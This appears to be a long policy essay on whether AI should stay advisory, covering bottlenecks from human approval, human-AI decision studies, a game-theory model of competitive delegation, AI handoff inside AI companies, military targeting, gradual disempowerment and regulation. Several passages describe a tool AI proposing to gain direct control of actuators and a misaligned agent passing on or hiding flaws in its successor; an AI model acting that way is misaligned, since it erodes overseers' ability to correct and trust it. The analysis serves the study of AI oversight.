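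The strongest evidence for Gwern's argument comes from systems that learn by acting. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their decisions show little about what happens after one. But AlphaGo explored in a game where losing did no harm. An AI planner could likewise practise on a simulated river and then advise a board.

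An advisory limit therefore reduces a system's intelligence less than Gwern suggests, because it restricts what the system may do in the world and can leave its training unchanged. Scientist AI would lose more, since its training never rewards the predictor for results. But leaving the training unchanged carries a safety risk, because a planner that learned by pursuing rewards in a simulated river may have acquired goals its designers never intended.

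*Tools want to become agents*, a short essay, argues that the best plan a tool AI can find may be to use the tool itself as an agent, since the AI is one of its owner's resources. The dam's planner might correctly report that fewer crops would flood if the board connected the planner to the gate motors. The board should treat that as a proposal to change the system's role, and decide on it separately from choosing a release plan.

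### What the waiting costs

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, shows how much one slow step holds back a whole process. If the human step takes a share h of the original time, and everything else becomes k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose the river authority needs ten hours to plan a release, including a two-hour board meeting. If software does the other eight hours of work 100 times faster, in about five minutes, the whole process becomes only 4.8 times faster (1/(0.2 + 0.008)). Even if the software took no time, the process would be only 5 times faster. With the 100-times-faster software, cutting the meeting to one hour would raise the speed-up from 4.8 to 9.3.

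Gwern applies Amdahl's law to high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the trading speed, a crippling limit in that business. Amdahl's law measures only the delay, so the harm it causes has to be worked out separately. At the dam, the meeting now takes up 96 percent of the planning time, but if the storm is four days away, the town loses nothing by waiting two hours.

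AI agents can spend most of their time waiting for people, as they have at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports from the same study, in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, that Claude sessions spent 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents had risen from 10 to 22 percent.

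Without all that waiting, a session would finish five times sooner, but Anthropic would not necessarily produce five times as much. One person may be busy all day running five agents that are each idle 80 percent of the time. Some of the waiting also has nothing to do with approval, because people need time to decide what to ask for next. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

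In some departments, people can't review everything their AI agents write. Hochstein relays the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read a week of that output: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, more than the 168 hours in a week. The agents do little to help people choose what to read. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger. An authority could therefore save time without delegating any decisions by having its software rank requests by what will happen if nobody answers.

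Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests than others. Auto mode replaces most human approvals, but that may not explain the whole gap, because the company describes no controls for other differences between the two groups. Developers with long, well-defined tasks have the most to gain from auto mode, and they might have shipped more anyway. Others may have switched it on at the start of a busy project.

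Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, made a similar comparison more carefully. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a developer from the same week a year earlier who was active on the corresponding date and had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. They also ran the analysis on coding tools without AI to check whether their method found false effects. Anthropic could get a clearer answer by switching auto mode on for randomly chosen teams.

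Even if the whole 25 percent is causal, it is much smaller than the fivefold gain that the waiting time seems to imply. The two figures come from different groups of users, but they suggest that routine approvals cause only part of the waiting, or that something else limits output.

### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They measured the effects at each stage of software production. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

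| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. If the elasticity were zero, extra code would be worthless without extra human effort, and if it were well above 1, extra code could largely make up for a shortage of people.

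For a single stage, with AI output A and human effort H given equal weight for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 means

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amounts of AI code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI code raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited amount raises it only to 1.26. The stage can produce more than that only if people do more or the AI takes over their part.

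Anthropic's 25 percent increase in pull requests might also lead to a smaller increase in releases. Agents that work alongside the developer increased pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. At that ratio, 25 percent more pull requests would mean about 8 percent more releases.

Gwern could reply that this supports the argument, because people are the slow step and agents could take over review and release too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* predicts something similar in AI research, where each additional human step a company hands over should speed up the work more than the last. But reviewers may be holding back software that few people would use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. They cannot tell whether the extra apps were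 poor or just hard to find, but in either case faster approval would not have brought them users.

Agents also still fail at much of the work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, in its own research in October 2026, agents completed without human help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of writing code that serves models to users. If a project needed five of the shorter tasks in a row, and success on each was independent of the others, agents would finish it unaided about 2 percent of the time.

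These estimates may soon be out of date, because the rate had doubled since March for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that overall research progress will lag behind such measures because research has many bottlenecks. In September, people still set the company's research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

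### When a person improves the answer

The delay is harder to justify because people don't reliably make decisions better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by a modest margin of about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses appeared in tasks where people chose between options, as they would if AI were limited to advice. The combination did best where people were already better than the AI, and lost accuracy where the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks.

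More recent medical trials are somewhat more encouraging. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors to decide how to manage a set of cases. Doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual reference sources, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, although the margin of error was wide. Giving doctors the final say therefore had no clear effect on accuracy in these cases, but it took up their time.

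Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, software sent most scans to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. The number of readings fell by 44 percent, while radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method. Results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that came to light between screenings, with 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 under the usual method. The trial shows that a health service can nearly halve the human work on a decision without losing accuracy, but it had no group in which the software decided alone, so it does not show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary.

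*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) found that people forecasting with a capable AI assistant were about a quarter more accurate than people whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by some of the same researchers, tested whether human forecasts could improve the AI's. Showing two models the median human forecast made them 17 to 28 percent more accurate, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still.

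Averaging helps when the two make different mistakes. Suppose the AI's forecasts of inflow have a typical error of 10 percent and a hydrologist's have one of 15 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has a typical error of

½ × √(10² + 15²) ≈ 9 percent

The hydrologist improves the forecast despite being less accurate than the AI. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the combined forecast has an error of about 11 percent, and the authority would do better with the AI alone. A hydrologist who reads the AI's forecast first will probably repeat some of its errors, which raises the correlation.

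A veto cannot average anything, because the board can only accept or reject a plan. It improves the result if

(1 − a) × c × L > a × f × D

Here a is the share of the AI's plans that are sound, c is the share of bad plans the board stops, and f is the share of sound plans it stops by mistake. L is the loss from carrying out a bad plan, and D is the loss from blocking a sound one. If 95 percent of plans are sound and L equals D, the board has to reject bad plans at more than 19 times the rate at which it rejects sound ones. If 99 percent are sound, the ratio has to exceed 99, or about five if L is 20 times D. As the AI improves, a veto remains worthwhile mainly for decisions where a bad plan would be disastrous and blocking a sound one would do little harm.

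People can still be that selective if they know something the AI does not. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people and programs played as teams. For years the human partner helped by choosing between the programs' suggestions, but from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of the human, sometimes through a misclick. In chess, however, the program has the whole position, and nobody disputes that the aim is to win. At the dam, a board member may know something that no gauge records, such as that contractors parked their machinery on the flood plain this morning.

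Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence that such knowledge helps. Among sessions with users who seemed to be novices at the task, 15 percent ended in verified success, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate knowledge. The comparison adjusted for the type and value of the work, but Claude judged users' expertise from the transcripts, and experts may differ from novices in other ways. Most of the improvement was between novice and intermediate users, so board members may not need to match the best hydrologists.

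Members need to know when to defer to the AI. For every plan, the authority could ask each member whether they know a relevant fact that the AI lacked. Members who reject a plan without naming such a fact may be replacing the AI's forecast with a worse one. They may also disagree with how much weight the plan gives the crops, and nobody can score that disagreement for accuracy.

Counting only human mistakes would be misleading. Gwern notes that human error causes most airline accidents and doubts that pilots make flying safer overall, but accident statistics don't include the crashes that pilots prevented. A list of bad vetoes would likewise omit the floods that the board avoided.

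### Which decisions are cheap to keep

In about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic found that users made around 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per request. When users made most of the decisions about how to do the work, Claude took about eight actions before returning to them. When they left most of both kinds of decision to Claude, it took about 16.

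The same division would suit the dam, where the cost depends on how often a decision comes up and how long it can wait.

| Decision | How often | Time available | Cost of keeping it with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to weigh crops against the town | Once a season | Weeks | Very low |
| Which release plan to adopt | Once a week | Days | Low |
| Whether a gauge is faulty | Many times a day | Minutes | High |
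| Whether to shut a gate when a turbine fails | Rarely | Seconds | Possibly the turbine hall |

The board adds most to the decisions at the top of the table, because they depend on values and local knowledge. It would add least to the gauge checks, where software can compare hundreds of readings and a person usually has no extra information. Its contribution to choosing a release plan falls between these. Meeting to choose the plan adds little delay, but it improves the result only if members can recognize a bad plan.

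A human decision can also become a larger share of a project's time when AI speeds up the other work. Suppose an AI company spends 90 days training a model, and its managers then take two days to decide whether to release it. Their review adds about 2 percent to the training time. If agents shorten the training to nine days, the same review adds 22 percent, and a rival training at that speed could get almost a quarter of the way through its next model in those two days. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* finds that people still make these decisions, and warns that a company loses more by holding back with each step it automates.

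## Competitive pressure to delegate, and ways to resist it

A river authority can decide slowly because nobody else runs its dam, but a company with rivals may lose customers while its managers deliberate. The company may therefore let AI decide even if its managers would rather not. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this happens.

### The delegation game

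Suppose two firms each choose whether to keep a certain kind of decision with people or delegate it to AI. The table gives invented profits, with the firm's own profit first and its rival's second.

| | Rival keeps human decisions | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps human decisions** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Firm delegates** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps decisions with people, the firm earns 5 by delegating to AI and 3 by holding back. If the rival delegates, the firm earns 2 by delegating and 1 by holding back. Delegating earns more in both cases, so it is the dominant choice. The rival reasons the same way, so both delegate and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back.

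A regulator can change this by fining firms that delegate. If p is the probability of detection and F is the fine, delegating costs a firm pF on average. Keeping human decisions becomes dominant when

3 > 5 − pF and 1 > 2 − pF

The first condition requires an expected penalty above 2 and the second requires one above 1, so an expected penalty above 2 satisfies both. A regulator that detects one violation in ten would need a fine of more than 20, four times what a firm earns when it is the only one delegating. If the regulator detected half of violations, a fine just above 4 would be enough.

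A penalty that is too small can leave the honest firm worse off than its rival. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a firm earns 3.5 by delegating while its rival holds back. But if the rival has already delegated, the firm earns 0.5 by delegating too and 1 by holding back. The stable result is that one firm breaks the rule and earns 3.5, while the other obeys it and earns 1.

The most important assumption is that both firms do worse when both delegate than when neither does. If AI made good enough decisions that each firm earned 4 when both delegated, there would be no dilemma, and a rule against delegating would cost each firm 1. People who disagree about the advisory limit often disagree about how much firms would earn if both delegated.

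The outcome of the game also depends on how often delegation fails and who bears the loss. If delegation fails 30 percent of the time and each failure causes a loss of 8, the average loss is 2.4. A firm that bears all of it will keep people making the decisions, even without a fine. But if outsiders bear three quarters of it, the firm's average loss is only 0.6, and it will delegate. Competition is therefore most dangerous where AI usually works and its rare failures hurt people outside the firm.

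Firms that compete year after year can sometimes restrain each other. Each keeps human decisions as long as the other does, and delegates permanently if the other breaks ranks. Let δ be the value a firm puts on next year's profit relative to this year's. Restraint pays if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 2/3. This assumes that the rival notices within a year. With δ at 0.9, restraint still pays if the rival takes three years to notice, but not if it takes four. It also fails if one year's advantage decides the whole contest, because the threat of later retaliation then means little.

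### Handoff inside AI companies

AI companies face this pressure in developing AI itself. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, people hand over the work first, then the review of that work, and finally the decisions. Each further step gains the companies more because the tasks people still do limit the overall speed (Amdahl's law). These companies also expect that an early lead could become permanent once their models help build the next ones, and restraint between rivals breaks down when they expect this.

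Apollo Research distinguishes two kinds of decisions. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run. Authorization means approving steps where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people had no meaningful role beyond setting the direction. Senior staff and safety committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

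Anthropic measures the handover of work with a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People work without AI |
| AL1 and AL2 | People do most of the work, with increasing help from AI |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large pieces under close direction, and people make the choices and join the pieces together |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve |
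| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously |

杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. This work was at AL4. More than 90 percent of all the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at the same time.

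The method behind the 26 percent leaves room for error. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how people and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude tends to overstate or understate its own part in the work, the second copy might well repeat the mistake.

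A person still approves the results of AI-led work, so the figure also does not mean that Claude makes 26 percent of the company's decisions. But a person who gives only a high-level request no longer makes the smaller choices, and those can determine the result, as they did in Anthropic's trial with specialists. A company could also report a modest overall share while AI leads every task in one line of research, so Apollo wants companies to identify such lines separately.

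Apollo reports that the companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028. If the AI-led share rose by another 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100 percent in early 2028. But two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

The best outside estimate of what Anthropic gains by delegating work to AI comes from the evaluator METR. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, with about 80 percent of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. These gains are strong evidence that delegating work speeds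 up development. But people still made the go/no-go decisions, so the gains do not show that delegating those decisions too would add much.

The harm could also grow from one model to the next. A misaligned agent that helped train and test its successor could pass on its flaws or hide them, and the successor would be more capable. Apollo calls this a misalignment cycle. This is one reason to think both companies could do worse if both delegate, and much of the damage would fall on people who work for neither.

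### Military decisions

Armed forces face similar pressure with fewer restraints. No regulator can fine an enemy, and neither side can inspect the other's command software. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

AI can greatly reduce the staff needed to select targets. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes an American army corps that used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps to identify targets. With about 20 people, the corps roughly matched the efficiency of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. The comparison measures speed and staffing, but not whether the smaller team chose targets as carefully.

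A person can still approve each decision but spend very little time on it. Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mostly to confirm that the target was male. His account relies on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

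Commanders have their own reasons to be cautious about delegation, because failures can kill their own or allied forces. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and British investigators found that its training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system. A military suffers directly when it loses its own aircraft, so it has more reason to guard against such mistakes than against those that kill foreign civilians.

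Companies that supply the military can also lose business by setting limits. In February 2026, the Pentagon moved to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic had risked a major contract and a rival gained one, much as in the game. But if OpenAI's limits are as firm as it says, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits it had rejected from Anthropic, and competition weakened them less than the dispute suggests.

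### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from individual firms to whole societies. It begins with two reasons why economies and governments serve people reasonably well. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, which gives companies and states a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

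In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and so does people's influence as workers and customers. A state funded by taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less and has less reason to represent them. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of their profits on changing law and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

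Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause much of people's loss of control, which could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner. Firms with strict human oversight would fall behind those that gave AI substantial control. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, so fewer people would be able to take the decisions back. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but lose most of their influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

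An advisory limit addresses only part of this problem. A company could comply fully with the limit by reserving every major decision for its board, and still dismiss all its other staff. Those people would lose the influence that came from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out organised resistance. The scenario's feedback loops all make the problem worse, whereas past technologies also provoked movements and laws that redirected them. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People may also react to the effects they expect from AI before they occur, as customers do in a bank run. A society that feared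 losing control could therefore change course abruptly, with serious conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that each protection depends on others that are weakening at the same time. A strike, for example, works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička is right that they give too little attention to conflict in their scenario, but people would have to resist while they still had bargaining power. Recent legislation gives some support to both views, since California and Illinois have passed laws that reserve decisions for professionals, while Britain has loosened its general restriction.

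Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that new AI methods can appear quickly but their use spreads over decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Testing and regulation slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They expect many jobs to shift towards supervising AI and think poorly controlled systems will often be too unreliable to make business sense.

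The study of GitHub developers fits this view, since releases rose far less than coding activity, but the rise in AI-led work at Anthropic fits it badly. An AI company is probably the easiest place to adopt AI, because the staff build the tools and most of the work is already on a computer. A hospital also has to change its equipment, contracts and training. Slow adoption may therefore give most of society years to prepare, but it offers the least protection in AI research, where Apollo sees the greatest danger.

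### Liability and professional rules

Liability raises the expected penalty in the game by making a firm pay for harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the award was only about C$800, and few customers would bring a case for so little. Even a company that is clearly liable can therefore find it cheaper to pay the occasional claim than to employ people to check every answer.

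Larger losses have had more effect. Narayanan and Kapoor note that safety failures contributed to the end of Uber's and Cruise's self-driving car programmes, while Waymo, which had a better record, expanded. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. The victim and the cause were easy to identify in that case. When an AI adviser slightly worsens thousands of loan or staffing decisions, people may be unable to prove which losses it caused.

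Liability also has an upper limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an accident would cost $10 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, lawsuits could recover at most a tenth of the damage. A regulator therefore has to act before the accident if it wants the company to take the rest into account.

Professional rules penalize individuals. A doctor or lawyer who signs whatever the software produces can lose their licence, and every firm in the field faces the same rule, so a firm that obeys it loses less business to competitors. But enforcement has not stopped careless delegation. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. Courts find these errors because opposing lawyers look up the cases. When someone approves an AI's research plan,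 there is no opponent with a reason to check it, and AI researchers have no professional licence that could be revoked.

### What customers and workers want

A firm gains less from delegating to AI when its rivals don't if customers prefer a person to be involved. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks, and each person rated nine. When AI could do the whole task, 15 percent of answers favoured letting it do everything, and 16 percent favoured letting it do nothing. People wanted the most automation for travel, which averaged 2.40 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the least for mental health and emotional support, which averaged 1.51.

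They trusted human workers and human-AI teams about equally, at 3.41 and 3.43 out of 5, and trusted an AI agent alone less, at 3.02. Desired automation was much more closely associated with trust than with expected savings. It was about 1.9 points higher at the highest trust rating than at the lowest, compared with a difference of about 0.3 points for expected savings. If people's purchases match their answers, a firm that delegates to cut its prices will attract few customers who do not already trust its AI.

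The support for human control is weaker than it first appears. Many participants described an agent that would do most of the work and leave them the final say, but only 8.8 percent of the usable written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or some other form of control. Participants who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of it automated. They may have used AI because they already liked delegating, but if using AI makes people more willing to delegate, support for human control will weaken as more people use agents.

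The survey was hypothetical, and 62 percent of participants already had a positive view of AI. It also did not cover businesses that buy AI services, which may care more about price and speed.

Workers seem to want a larger role than efficiency requires. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, which found that workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. But employers usually decide how to organise the work, so these preferences slow delegation only where workers can bargain over it or are hard to replace.

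### Disclosing which decisions people keep

Companies cannot easily restrain each other if none of them knows what the others delegate. The disclosures about reserved decisions that Apollo proposes would help. In the game, they make detection more likely and shorten the time before a rival notices. But a company that had kept its reserved decisions might also drop them after learning from a disclosure that its rival had done so.

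One option Apollo recommends is confidential reports to government, which would let officials act without showing each company how far its rivals had gone. It also recommends that outsiders check the reports, because companies now choose what to publish and how to measure it. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report their automation levels.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give several outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Its first major test of such openness had mixed results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still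 publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted evidence. Apollo adds that the assessment dropped a planned check on how much computing power went to safety.

The redactions show how competition can weaken disclosure, because details that would let outsiders verify a claim may also help a rival. A list of decisions reserved for people is easier to disclose, since a company can state that only people may approve a model's release without revealing anything about how it trained the model.

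### Building tools instead of autonomous general AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties can still be a tool. Aguirre would stop every company at once from building what he sees as the most dangerous systems, those that combine all three at or above the level of the best people, and have them build powerful tools for medicine, science and education instead.

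He would enforce this mainly by limiting computing power. Governments would measure how much each company used and set hard caps on the amount used to train and run AI. Few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could use the chips to check compliance and build limits into the hardware. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited tools would get some protection from that liability. Regulation would become stricter as systems became more capable.

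In the delegation game, the caps would reduce the reward for delegating alone, and the difference in liability would make tools relatively more profitable. Aguirre also argues that the expected reward is partly an illusion, because a company or country that built superhuman AI would lose power to it. If that is correct, the firm that delegates alone earns less than 5. But companies act on the payoffs they expect, so this argument would restrain them only if they believed it.

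Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. If better methods doubled what developers could do with the same chips each year, a fixed cap would allow systems eight times as powerful after three years, so governments would have to keep lowering it. A cap also does not ensure that people keep making the decisions. A company could connect a permitted tool to its payment system and let it make payments on its own, so Aguirre's proposal needs limits on use as well as development.

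Timing is the harder problem. Aguirre wrote in March 2025, when companies were only starting to focus on agents. By late 2026, general models worked as agents for long periods, so governments would have to either withdraw products that people already use or set the boundary well above current systems. Aguirre leaves room for more autonomous AI later, but he wants humanity to choose it deliberately, once people know how to build and govern it safely.

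### Limits agreed among rivals

A company that limits itself while its rivals continue earns a payoff of 1. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The organisers of a November statement that called the company unsafe cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The State of AI describes an Anthropic report that supports keeping open the option of a pause if leading companies in several countries stop together on terms others can verify. Anthropic would not commit to stopping alone because it thought this would change who leads and achieve little else.

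The game supports that reasoning as far as profit is concerned. It does not show that a unilateral commitment is worthless, because stopping alone could still reduce the total risk, give regulators time or make it easier for a second company to follow. Anthropic also benefits from its own conclusion. Its argument would be more convincing if it had said exactly which agreement would make it stop.

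OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested something between a unilateral pause and a treaty. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Companies would adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and no company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in response.

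But the loss does not reflect the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two companies could report the same loss and have models with very different abilities. They could also give those models very different authority, because the loss does not measure whether a person still approves a release. The milestones for monitoring would matter more than the loss for keeping AI limited to advice, but each company would need a way to confirm that the others had met them.

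Governments could apply one rule to companies in several countries. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

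The G20 includes both the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, so a G20 agreement could cover the most important rivals. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block an agreement, and it voted against two United Nations texts on military AI in 2025. The proposal has no penalties yet. A promise that humans will stay in control would also be hard to enforce, because a company whose managers approve whatever its agents propose could claim to be keeping it. Negotiators could make the promise easier to enforce by listing specific decisions that only people may make, starting with releasing a new model and reducing the monitoring of agents, and by giving inspectors access to records of those decisions.

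Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, so Britain may not set an example first. Waiting would spare British companies rules that their competitors do not face, but Britain would be asking other countries to accept a limit that it had not yet put into its own law.
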